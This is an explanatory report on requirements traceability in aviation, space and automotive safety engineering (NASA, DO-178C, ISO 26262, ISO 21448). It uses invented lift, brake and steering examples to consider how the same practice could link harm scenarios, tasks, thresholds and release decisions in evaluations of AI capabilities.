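# Requirements traceability in safety-critical engineering as a model for AI capability assessment

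## What is requirements traceability, and what would it link in an AI assessment?

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording where each requirement on a system came from and which test or analysis shows that the system meets it. Builders of aircraft, cars and spacecraft use it where a fault can kill people. The DO-178C standard requires it for aviation software, and ISO 26262 requires it for car electronics. The record is usually a large table, called a traceability matrix, which a reviewer can read from the danger that led to a requirement to the test that checks it, or in reverse.

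People who assess advanced AI models face a similar problem. They test a model because they worry that someone could use it to do serious harm, and somebody then decides whether to release it. Readers of any such assessment can reasonably ask how firmly the test is linked to the worry, and the decision to the test. Whether engineers' traceability practices would help depends on what exactly engineers link, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

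### Hazards, requirements and links

A loss is an outcome that those responsible will not accept, such as deaths or a large theft. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough outside conditions. A lift moving with its doors open is a hazard, but it leads to a loss only if a passenger steps forward at the wrong moment. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they control the lift but not the passenger.

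A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the lift's motor must stay off until every door lock engages". *Verification*, a chapter in a systems-engineering course text, says that a requirement is not legitimate if engineers cannot verify it, and that they should decide how to check it while they are still analysing the requirements.

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Traceability is bidirectional when people can follow the links both ways. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, using wording from an international vocabulary standard, describes such an association as "discernible in either direction". Someone can then start at a hazard and find every test that bears on it, or start at a test and find the hazard that justifies it. One requirement may need several tests, some of which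 may also serve other requirements.

Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. NASA's shorthand is that verification shows "you built it right" and validation shows "you built the right thing". If the lift's doors close after four seconds, as the requirement says, but a wheelchair user needs seven, the lift passes verification but fails validation.

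Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems-engineering symposium, applied the terms "verification" and "validation" to both the requirements and the finished product. Verifying the requirements means checking that they meet basic standards of quality, such as completeness, and validating them means checking that they represent what the customer needs. Verifying the product means checking for objective evidence that it satisfies the requirements, and validating it means checking that it serves the customer when typical operators run it in a typical setting. A trace table helps mainly with verifying the product and somewhat with verifying the requirements. It can be perfect even when the requirements do not represent what the customer needs.

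### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the relation between requirements and tests as a V, with time running from left to right. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, credits the description to Forsberg and Mooz. In 1991 they placed user needs at the upper left of the V and a system validated by its users at the upper right.

*Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a guide for builders of road-traffic technology, lays out a project as a V. The left side goes down through four documents. The first, the concept of operations, describes what users want to do with the system. From it, engineers write the system requirements, then a high-level design that divides the work among subsystems, then a detailed design for each part. They build the system at the bottom of the V, then go up the right side through unit tests,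 subsystem verification, system verification and system validation.

Four plans link the specifications on the left side of the V to the tests on the right, which is why the model has that shape. The unit test plan is paired with the detailed design, the subsystem plan with the high-level design, the system verification plan with the system requirements, and the validation plan with the concept of operations. Engineers write each plan alongside its paired specification, long before there is anything to test, and in doing so they often find that a requirement is too vague to check. Mistakes in the concept of operations are the most expensive because the tests meant to catch them come last.

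*Systems Engineering for ITS*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), makes the same split in a simplified V, where the system is tested against the requirements and validated against the needs. FHWA's fuller guidebook also places decision gates between the steps, where managers and other interested parties judge whether the last step's results are good enough to go on. Small projects may pass these gates informally.

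### What NASA requires people to link

A rule in NASA's software engineering handbook, *SWE-052*, shows how the V's general pattern works in practice. Under this rule, the project manager "shall perform, record, and maintain" bidirectional traceability between six pairs of items. The word "shall" marks a mandatory action in the directive the handbook is based on (NASA, 2022), which is in effect from March 2022 to March 2027.

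The pairs that apply depend on the class of the software. NASA classifies its software by use, how much people depend on it, complexity, and investment. Class A covers human spaceflight; Class B, uncrewed spacecraft and large aircraft; Class C, mission support and major research facilities; Class D, basic science and engineering tools; Class E, trials of design concepts; and Class F, office and IT systems.

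| Link that the project must maintain | Classes A, B, C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements to software requirements | yes | no | yes |
| Software requirements to system hazards | yes | yes | no |
| Software requirements to design components | yes | no | no |
| Design components to code | yes | no | no |
| Software requirements to verifications | yes | yes | yes |
| Software requirements to non-conformances (recorded defects) | yes | yes | yes |

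NASA requires none of these links for Class E software and does not allow safety-critical software in that class. It does allow safety-critical software in Class D, where it still requires links from hazard to requirement and from requirement to test, but not the links through design and code. NASA added the hazard link in the 2019 revision, when it also merged three neighbouring rules into this one.

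NASA calls an item with no parent an orphan. The handbook has the project team and the safety assurance staff discuss whether they need it. If they do, they write the missing source. Otherwise it is surplus, which adds complexity and more possible points of failure. Orphans also appear later, when people change one end of a link and forget the other. In one example from the handbook, independent reviewers received only the changes to a set of requirements, never the full set. They spent effort on requirements that the project had already deleted, because the child requirements stayed in their files after the parents were removed.

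### A small trace table with two faults

Here is an invented trace table for the lift. A real one would have hundreds of rows.

| Row | Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1: car moves with a door open | R1: motor stays off until every door lock engages | T1: order a trip with one lock open; motor must stay off |
| 2 | H1 | R2: brake engages within half a second if a lock opens in mid-trip | T2: open a lock in mid-trip and time the brake |
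| 3 | H2: doors crush a passenger | R3: closing doors reopen when they meet an obstacle | T3: put a test block in the doorway |
| 4 | H3: car runs past the top floor | R4: brake engages when the car passes the upper limit switch | none |
| 5 | none | none | T4: hold two floor buttons for five seconds; car enters service mode |

Reading the table from left to right shows that the requirement in row 4 has no test. The brake may work at the top of the shaft, but nobody has evidence that it does, and the hazard behind R4 is as serious as any in the table. NASA treats an empty cell like this as a defect in the set of tests, and the engineers' job is to write the missing test. Sometimes they cannot, because the requirement is vague or the test would wreck the equipment, and then they need to reconsider the requirement.

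Row 5 has a test without a requirement, a fault that is visible only when reading from right to left. There may be an innocent reason, such as T4 being left over from an older lift, or the customer asking for a service mode that nobody wrote down. The more worrying possibility is an unintended function, something the system can do that isn't in the requirements. A programmer may have added the service mode for convenience, and the car may well ignore the door locks in that mode. The lift would then violate R1, but T1 would still pass because it never enters service mode.

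If all four tests in the table pass, a summary of the pass rate would show 100 per cent, even though one hazard is untested and another may have been reintroduced indirectly. The table also omits any hazard that nobody thought of. If nobody considered fire in the shaft, there is no row for fire and so no empty cell to show the gap.

### The same chain for an AI model

In an AI assessment, the tested system is a model, and the test is a capability evaluation, which examines what the model can do, here with regard to serious harm. Evaluators can seldom test the harm itself, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the harmful step. For example, they might use a practice network in place of a hospital's. The result depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. The result has consequences only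 if a threshold has been set beforehand, meaning a level of capability at which a decision or a duty follows.

Put in order, these give a chain of five items. The example is again invented.

1. The harm scenario is a stated account of who uses or misuses the system, by what steps, to what harm. Many sources call it a threat model. Example: a gang with little technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.
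2. The capability claim states that the model can, or cannot, carry out a step on which the scenario depends. Example: without expert help, the model cannot get from one infected office computer to the records server.
3. The task tests the claim. Example: thirty simulated office networks, each with a records server to reach.
4. The threshold says what score would overturn the claim. Example: success on more than three of the thirty.
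5. The decision follows from the threshold. Example: above it, the developer holds the model back until it has added safeguards.

The two faults in the lift table can also occur in an AI assessment. Row 4 is a scenario with no task. Row 5 is a task that nobody can connect to a scenario, perhaps a popular benchmark that the team runs because it is readily available. Its score may look impressive in a release document but have no bearing on any decision.

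Some links need much more argument than those in the lift table. Connecting "order a trip with one lock open" to "motor stays off" takes little explanation. To connect thirty simulated networks to a real hospital, someone has to explain why the simulations are hard in the same way, and why the limit is three and not ten. Engineers have met a mild form of this problem. In the handbook's account of the Orbital Space Plane, a NASA project, the contractor's matrices left out the reasons for the requirements, and reviewers could not understand the work from them. Readers of an AI trace would have the same difficulty if it recorded only the links and not the reasons for them.

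### Where the analogy looks strained

The most obvious difficulty is that traceability depends on engineers writing requirements first and then building software to meet them. One benefit NASA expects from its matrices is that developers build only what is required, so the trace should reveal any surplus function as an anomaly. With a large AI model, developers choose data, a training objective and an amount of computing, and the model's abilities come out of training. Developers do set goals and train towards them, but much of what the model can do corresponds to no written goal. By the standard of the lift table, nearly every ability of the model is an unintended function. There is also no obvious document that could supply the missing requirements, since a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses.

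In an AI assessment, traceability is weakest in the middle of the V. No design component or line of code corresponds to "can move through an office network", so the assessment cannot link requirement to design or design to code. It can still link danger to claim and claim to test, roughly the pair of links that NASA keeps for safety-critical software in Class D. So careful engineers do accept a chain without the middle, but NASA accepts it for engineering tools and minor experiments. For software that flies a crew, NASA also requires the links through design and code.

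The tests also tend to look for opposite results. Most of the evidence in a trace table shows that a system does what it should, such as a lift's brake engaging on the test bench. An evaluator with a claim like the one in the example hopes to see nothing happen. NASA's safety analysts do list "must not work" functions beside the "must work" ones, but a designer has usually added something to prevent the function, such as a lock or a power-off state at start-up, and the test can target that. If the model fails to reach the records server, testers can't tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability or whether they prompted it badly and gave it the wrong tools.

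## How does aviation software link hazards to requirements, code and tests?

Engineers who write software for airliners follow DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published in December 2011. Neither body is a regulator, but the document matters because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it, through an advisory circular, as a way for manufacturers to show that their software meets the regulations, according to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools.

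DO-178C covers only the software part of the chain from hazards to tests. Hazards are identified outside the standard, and the whole chain depends on how well that is done.

### From a hazard to a software level

Before anyone writes code, safety assessors list the ways functions across the whole aircraft could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Their methods come from ARP4754A and ARP4761, two guidelines by the engineering society SAE. The software engineers then receive the system requirements their software must meet and a software level from A to E. This level is aviation's version of an assurance level, a grade that is set by the hazard's severity and determines how much evidence engineers must produce.

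Level A is for software whose misbehaviour could contribute to a catastrophic failure, such as the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D correspond to failures that the assessors class as hazardous, major and minor, and Level E to failures with no effect on safety. Each level except E has a list of objectives, such as "high-level requirements comply with system requirements". Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, counted 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C. Level A is more demanding mostly because it has stricter test coverage and a longer list of checks that someone other than the person who did the work must carry out.

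### One braking requirement, from hazard to test result

In an invented example, the safety assessors for an airliner with computer-controlled brakes ask what happens if the brakes are already on when the wheels touch the runway. The wheels cannot spin up, the tyres burst, and the aircraft may leave the runway. The assessors class this as hazardous, so the software is Level B. The chain from hazard to tests runs as follows.

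1. System requirement SYS-14: the brakes stay off until the aircraft is on the ground, whatever the pilot does with the pedals.
2. High-level requirement HLR-31: the software commands zero brake pressure until sensors on both main landing-gear legs have reported the aircraft's weight for 0.2 seconds.
3. Low-level requirements. LLR-112: read both sensors every 10 milliseconds, and set the on-ground flag after 20 consecutive readings of "weight" from both. LLR-113: while the flag is off, set the pressure command to zero.
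4. Source code: two short functions, each with a recorded link to its low-level requirement.
5. Test cases. TC-112a supplies 19 readings of "weight" and then one of "no weight", and the flag must stay off. TC-112b supplies 20, and the flag must come on. TC-31 holds the pedal down through a simulated touchdown, and the pressure command must stay at zero for 0.2 seconds.
6. Test procedure TP-9: the steps for loading the program onto the type of computer that the aircraft carries, feeding in the signals and reading out the response.
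7. Test result TR-9: the values that the testers measured, the version of the program, and a pass or a fail.

George Romanski, who runs a company that certifies aviation software and sells tools for the purpose, distinguishes two kinds of software requirement in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). High-level requirements describe what the software does at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code from them. One high-level requirement often needs several low-level ones, and a low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. The low-level tests TC-112a and TC-112b check that one small piece of code is right, while the high-level test TC-31 checks that the pieces work together.

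Someone worried about burst tyres can follow the identifiers from the hazard down to TR-9. A programmer who wants to cut the 20 readings to 10, perhaps to make the brakes respond sooner, can follow them up from the code and see that a hazard depends on the number of readings.

### What engineers record, and who checks it

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for FAA engineers to the changes from DO-178B to DO-178C, lists separate sections of the standard for traceability in development and in verification. In development, engineers link system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level requirements to low-level requirements, and low-level requirements to source code. In verification, they link requirements to test cases, test cases to procedures, and procedures to results. They keep these links as trace data, a formal item of evidence.

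A link shows only that somebody thinks two items belong together. Reviewers and testers must also establish that the lower item implements the upper one. The table below draws on *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which works through the standard's objectives level by level. "Finished program" means the executable code that goes into the aircraft.

| Link | What engineers must show | Applies from | Independent check at Level B |
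|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement to high-level requirement | the lower requirement complies with the upper, is accurate and consistent, and traces to it | Level D | yes, except for the tracing |
| High-level to low-level requirement | the same | Level C | yes, except for the tracing |
| Low-level requirement to source code | the code complies with the requirement and traces to it | Level C | yes, except for the tracing |
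| High-level requirement to tests of the finished program | the program does what the requirement states and copes with abnormal inputs | Level D | no |
| Low-level requirement to tests of the finished program | the same | Level C | yes, except for abnormal inputs |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. For these links, it is first required at Level B, where Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives that need it, not counting those on test coverage. None of the ten concerns whether trace links exist. The author of the braking code may therefore check that the code has a link to LLR-112, but a colleague has to judge whether the code does what LLR-112 states. This seems sensible, since a wrong link is harder to spot than a missing one.

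Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code. Its chain goes from system requirement to high-level requirement to test, much like the shortened chain NASA accepts for its Class D software.

Every item in the chain also needs a label and a version. Holloway and Graydon point out that engineers could not establish traceability without baselines, which are fixed, agreed versions that later work refers to. If somebody changes LLR-112 from 20 readings to 10 and the link still points to TR-9, the recorded pass applies only to the old requirement.

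DO-178C does not specify how much explanation should accompany a link. Romanski's company gives each link an identifier, a version and a status that runs from "initial" to "passed" or "failed". When the connection isn't obvious, an engineer adds a written justification, which reviewers examine along with the link. The company added these justifications because the engineers who audit software for the FAA kept asking how the high-level and low-level requirements fitted together. Romanski has a commercial interest because he sells tools, but NASA's reviewers made a very similar complaint about the Orbital Space Plane.

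Romanski also insists that engineers must write tests from the requirements and never from the code. Some vendors offer tools that generate tests from the code, but these tests only check the code against itself. If the programmer had typed 2 instead of 20 in the braking function, a generated test would check for the flag after two readings, and the code would pass.

### Requirements without a parent

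Design work raises questions that the higher-level requirements don't answer. Suppose the programmers notice that the two landing-gear sensors might disagree. They write LLR-115: if the sensors disagree for more than one second, assume that one is broken and hold the brake pressure at zero until a mechanic resets the system. HLR-31 doesn't cover broken sensors, so LLR-115 has no parent. In DO-178C, this is called a derived requirement.

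Aviation software engineers may keep a requirement without a parent, but they must send it back to the people responsible for the system, including the safety assessors. Under NASA's rules, they would have to find a source for such an orphan or remove it. The duty to send these requirements back applies to high-level requirements even at Level D, and to low-level requirements from Level C upward. According to the FAA guide, the 2011 edition added feedback paths between software and system engineers and clarified the existing ones.

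LLR-115 shows why the duty exists. It looks cautious to the programmers and is consistent with HLR-31, because it can only keep the brakes off. But a safety assessor will remember that pilots landing in a crosswind often put one wheel down first. If the second wheel touches down more than a second later, the software declares a fault and the aircraft rolls down the runway with no brakes. The programmers couldn't easily have seen this, because they were working from one hazard without the assessors' full list.

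### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, with few reasons for them. Holloway and Graydon tried to write down the argument that would connect the objectives to safety, in a project for the FAA that began in 2012. They kept to the standard's own wording, declined to guess at reasons, and put off judging the argument until they had all of it. Its core, restated in five steps, is this:

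1. The high-level requirements faithfully carry out the system requirements given to the software.
2. The finished program does what the high-level requirements state.
3. So the program does what the system requirements state. In their vocabulary, it is correct.
4. The system requirements, together with any derived requirements that the assessors have reviewed, include everything that safety needs from the software.
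5. So the program is acceptably safe.

Trace links, reviews and tests support steps 1 and 2, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 is an assumption that the assessors have to make true, using their own guidelines, before and during the software work. In his 2012 paper *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway described this reasoning as "not explicitly stated, but definitely implied" (ED-12C is the European number for the same standard). He also accepted the common complaint that DO-178C is, strictly speaking, not a safety standard, because it deliberately excludes safety analysis.

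Let N be the set of everything that safety needs from the software, and R the set of requirements that the engineers receive. If R contains all of N, a program that meets all of R also meets all of N. If R omits one of those needs, meeting R does not show that the program meets that need, however many tests pass. In the braking example, suppose that the assessors had listed burst tyres as a hazard but forgotten about failing to stop. Software that never applied the brakes would then meet SYS-14. The return path for derived requirements would also help less, because an assessor looking at LLR-115 would have no hazard on the list to compare it with.

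System requirements can also be harmful. Holloway and Graydon note that if a requirement calls for a dangerous state, engineers who follow DO-178C may well implement it correctly. The software level also comes from outside DO-178C. If the assessors wrongly assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, the engineers will apply the shortest list of objectives and are more likely to miss critical errors.

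Many of the remaining objectives, such as those on planning, configuration management and quality assurance, concern how far anyone should trust steps 1 and 2. Holloway and Graydon put these in a separate "confidence argument" and found that every difference between Levels A and B belongs there. They had less success finding out why particular objectives are on the list. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. Holloway and Graydon concluded that such reasons are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to recover afterwards.

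Any comparison with AI has to start with step 4, which in aviation is the responsibility of a separate group with its own methods and accident records. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in fields where software developers usually write their own requirements. An AI developer that writes its own harm scenarios, tasks and thresholds is in much the same position. It could record a flawless trace from scenario to task to release decision, corresponding to steps 1 to 3, and this would show that the team tested what it set out to test. Adding more links would not show whether the scenarios include the harms that matter, which is step 4.

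Holloway and Graydon wonder whether even aviation can keep safety assessment separate from software development as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions and those functions become more interconnected.

### Does the standard work?

In his 2012 paper, Holloway called the evidence for the standard's success "quite strong". He wrote that nobody had yet attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and that software had made flying safer. His clearest example was ground-proximity warning systems, which had nearly eliminated accidents in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground. He was writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software played a part.

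Graydon and Holloway are much more cautious in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper that came out of a 2014 workshop. They accept that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but say little is known about whether the standards are responsible for it. A third factor, such as careful developers, could produce both compliance and good safety records. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and measuring it would be hard because serious accidents are rare, editions of the standards change, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or more autonomous ones.

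Researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a standard to "work". Graydon and Holloway found at least four possible meanings. A standard might limit the uncertainty in a claim about safety, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent (or keep incompetent ones out), or give certifiers leverage to insist on better designs. A standard could succeed in one of these senses and fail in another.

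The possible studies all have drawbacks. Counting accidents or defects under different standards is the most direct approach, but companies hold the data and have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. Experiments on one technique at a time could show cause and effect, but a technique may only work in combination with others, and professional engineers rarely have time to take part. Researchers could also test necessary conditions, such as whether different assessors interpret an objective the same way. That would expose weaknesses, but it couldn't show that a standard works.

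The evidence for traceability is therefore weaker than its long use suggests. Aviation's safety record also reflects the work of pilots, regulators, maintenance crews and accident investigators, and nobody has isolated the contribution of trace links. The main reason to copy them is that they expose particular faults, such as an untested requirement or an unreviewed assumption. Graydon and Holloway also cite some evidence that defects in requirements cause more trouble than defects in code. If so, the biggest problems are in step 4, where trace links help least.

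### Fixed objectives or explicit arguments?

Engineers disagree about whether a list of objectives is the right basis for confidence. DO-178C is only partly prescriptive, despite its reputation. As Holloway points out, a manufacturer may replace the activities the standard describes with others if the certification authority agrees. The objectives are much harder to avoid, and the manufacturer doesn't have to explain why meeting them makes its particular product safe.

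The main alternative is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system has a particular property. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between showing that engineers followed a good process and showing that the software has the integrity it needs. Evidence of a good process makes that integrity more likely but does not establish it. They propose to narrow the gap with an explicit argument about the product itself.

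On the other hand, established branches of engineering have detailed rules about which analyses to perform for each kind of product, and an assurance case that each applicant designs afresh may lack such rules. It may also be persuasive without being sound. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both people who trust compliance although the standards are inconsistent with one another and people who build assurance cases but ignore the experience in the standards. He thinks it is sensible to combine the two approaches.

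Holloway and Graydon give some support to that view, since they extracted an argument from a standard that never set one out. They found the argument's general structure adequate, given an effective safety process. They thought nobody could judge its detailed parts without seeing a real project's documents, which might justify the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products. The FAA was also then developing a short set of "overarching properties" as an optional route to approval, with assurance cases as one way to assess them.

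For AI, the combination would have to rely more on argument. DO-178 was first published in 1982, and most practitioners accept the objectives in its later editions, which draw on decades of practice. AI evaluators have no comparable experience, so a fixed list of objectives would be less well supported.

### What an AI evaluator could copy now

Some of these habits need no new theory, and the simplest is to give every scenario, claim, task, threshold and decision its own identifier and version. The thirty simulated office networks in the hospital example might be task set T-5, version 3, linked to claim C-5 and through it to scenario S-2. The model needs a version number too. In the Electronic Design interview, Romanski insists that the software that flies is the software his company tested. If a developer evaluates an early version of a model and releases a later one, a record with version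 numbers would show that the released model is not the one evaluated.

Evaluators could also review each link. The link from T-5 to C-5 would have a status, the name of a reviewer who didn't build the tasks, and a written explanation of the connection. Evaluators should write the explanation when they make the link, because people could later recover little of the reasoning behind DO-178C. The rule about writing tests from requirements also applies. Evaluators should choose tasks based on what the gang in S-2 would need to do, before they look at what the model is good or bad at.

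The return path for derived requirements may be the most useful habit to copy, and it takes very little effort. People who build evaluation tasks make many choices that no scenario mentions, such as assuming that nobody is watching the simulated network for intruders or giving the model two hours per attempt. Each choice is in effect a derived requirement, and they should send it back to whoever is responsible for the harm scenario. If the gang would have weeks to attack the hospital, a two-hour limit could make a dangerous model look harmless, and the engineer who set the limit to save computing costs may have no way of knowing that.

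## How do carmakers get from a hazard to a test?

Carmakers have a single standard, ISO 26262, that covers the work from the first list of hazards to trials in the finished vehicle. In aviation, software engineers receive their requirements from safety assessors who work under separate guidelines. ISO 26262 is voluntary and applies to the electrical and electronic systems, including software, of mass-produced road vehicles. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), replaced the 2011 edition, and ISO has since listed it for revision.

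### Listing the hazards

Engineers start by defining the "item", the system they are analysing. This item definition states what belongs to the system, what it does, how it connects to the rest of the vehicle and what the engineers assume about its use. For electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the force of the driver's hands, the item would include a sensor on the steering column, a control computer and the motor.

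Engineers may choose their own method for the next step, the hazard analysis and risk assessment. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied two methods to generic steering systems for the US Department of Transportation. In one, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts take each function and ask what would happen if it failed, did too much or too little, or worked in the wrong direction. For example, if power steering senses that the driver is turning the wheel the opposite way, the motor pushes in the wrong direction and the car moves sideways against the driver's wishes. In the other, STPA, analysts look for unsafe control decisions. The team ran the two analyses separately, so that hazards missed in one might turn up in the other. They ended with four hazards for power steering and six for steer-by-wire, where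 the driver's steering reaches the wheels only as an electronic signal.

Neither method can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues point out in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* that a claim to have dealt with all hazards is useful only if somebody has identified them all. They would have the carmaker add an argument, based on its best effort, that the search was thorough, that further hazards are unlikely, and that the people who searched were competent.

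### From hazard to assurance level

Analysts then give each hazard three scores for each driving situation where it could occur. Severity (S) is how badly people would be hurt, exposure (E) is how often cars are in that situation, and controllability (C) is whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm. The percentages below come from guidance in an annex to the standard.

| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
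|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | very low probability | at least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | under 1% of driving time | at least 90% avoid it |
| 3 | fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | (no such score) | over 10% of driving time | (no such score) |

The scores determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the car industry's assurance level. It runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard lists all 36 combinations in a table, but adding the scores gives the same results. If S + E + C is 10, the hazard is ASIL D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or below gives "QM" (quality management), meaning the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. A score of 0 on any scale also means no ASIL is needed.

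Suppose the power steering turns the car without a command at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. A collision at that speed could kill, so severity is S3. Drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could react in time, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D.

Lowering any one score by a step gives 9, which is ASIL C. With S2, the victims would probably survive. With E3, the situation would take up at most a tenth of driving time. With C2, at least nine in ten drivers could recover, as they might if the motor pushed in the right direction but too hard. Any of these changes reduces the evidence that the carmaker has to produce. These are some of the differences, using the standard's reference values for hardware:

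| Evidence | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot break the safety goal through a single fault | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Share of the remaining failure rate that cannot stay hidden until a second fault occurs | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Random hardware failures that break the safety goal | under 1 in 10 million hours | under 1 in 100 million hours |
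| Software tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself | recommended | highly recommended |
| Who carries out the final safety assessment | someone from another team, with a different direct superior | someone from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority |

A single judgement about drivers' reactions can therefore change the tolerated failure rate tenfold, and there may be little evidence for that judgement. The standard's guidance suggests a trial with 20 drivers to support a rating of C2. If all 20 cope, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 85 per cent of drivers would, because if only 85 per cent could cope, the chance of 20 successes would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent. To show with the same confidence that 99 per cent would cope, as C1 requires, they would need about 300 drivers without a failure, so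 the guidance allows expert judgement instead.

Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, criticises this part of the method because analysts assign ASILs before anyone has designed the warnings and displays that affect how drivers react, and because records from older cars may not apply to a new design. Her example is adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a distance from the car ahead. On a tightly curved motorway exit, the radar may lose track of that car, and the driver may run into the back of it. She takes S3, E2 and C0 or C1 from the standard's own examples, which gives a rating of QM, so the safety process does not cover a potentially fatal hazard. The final rating could be higher, because the standard takes the worst result over all driving situations. But she found it unclear what evidence supported the low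 controllability score, and aviation has many cases of pilots struggling to share control with automation.

### From safety goal to vehicle trial

Each hazard with an ASIL gets a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that has the same ASIL as the hazard. Engineers break this goal down into functional safety requirements, which define what the system must do to meet it, and technical safety requirements, which define how the design will do it. From these, they write requirements for the hardware and software. They plan a check at every level. The table follows the steering hazard through these levels, with invented details.

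| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | SG-1: the steering never turns the car unless the driver or another vehicle system asks for it | test drivers travel at 120 km/h while engineers inject a false steering command; the car must stay in its lane |
| Functional | FSR-4: after a fault in steering control, assistance stops within 100 milliseconds and a red warning lights up | inject faults in a parked car and time the response |
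| Technical | TSR-9: a second processor recalculates the motor command every 5 milliseconds and cuts the motor's power after three disagreements in a row | corrupt the main processor's output on a test bench |
| Hardware | HW-17: the second processor has its own switch in the motor's power line | open the switch at full current |
| Software | SW-52: the comparison routine counts disagreements and resets the count when the two values agree | run it with two disagreements, then with three |

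The bottom four checks are verification, and the top one is validation. A car at 120 km/h travels about 3.3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the false command can push the car out of its lane in that time, FSR-4 is wrong even if all four lower checks pass.

FSR-4 also shows why one requirement may need links to several goals. Switching off the motor prevents self-steering, but a sudden loss of assistance without warning is another of the four hazards that Becker and colleagues list. The red warning addresses that second hazard, and someone who saw a link only to SG-1 might delete it. FSR-4 would be dangerous in a steer-by-wire car with no mechanical backup, because switching off the motor would leave the driver unable to steer.

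Engineers may split a requirement between two parts of a design and give each part a lower ASIL if they can show that the parts are independent. In the example, the main and second processors might each be ASIL B and together support an ASIL D goal. If both ran the same faulty calculation, both would produce the same wrong command, and the second processor would never cut the power.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

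ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunction, which means that a system fails or departs from its design intent. ISO states that the standard does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which is how well they work when nothing is wrong. Van Eikema Hommes warns that this may leave out cases where no part fails but the parts interact unsafely. The US military's safety standard defines a hazard more broadly, to include any condition that could lead to an accident.

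In her cruise-control example, a radar that loses the car ahead on a tight bend may be working exactly as designed, in which case fault detection would not help because there is no fault.

Carmakers have a companion standard for such cases, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers look for functional insufficiencies rather than faults. These insufficiencies are weaknesses in what a system can do or in how its makers specified it. Engineers also look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness causes dangerous behaviour.

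Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe a hypothetical case in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles at its normal speed and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot predict the behaviour of people it cannot see. This stems from a gap in the specification, which does not mention hidden areas where pedestrians might be. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. From this, the engineers can write a new requirement that the car must respond to hidden pedestrians, then test the car against it.

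The safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users would be the same if the cause were a broken sensor. Nolte and colleagues therefore suggest analysing dangerous behaviour before looking for its cause. Engineers can then use ISO 26262 to look for faults, ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 for weaknesses in learned components. The team also acknowledges that engineers still struggle to turn goals for a whole vehicle into pass-or-fail criteria for its parts, whether or not the car uses AI.

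### Four areas of scenarios

SOTIF engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the car behaves safely in them and by whether anyone knows about them. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight, and the car stops | Area 2: a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car is going too fast to stop |
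| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian carries a canoe across the road; nobody has tried it, but the car would stop | Area 3: two workers carry a mirror across the road; nobody has thought of it, and the car would not stop |

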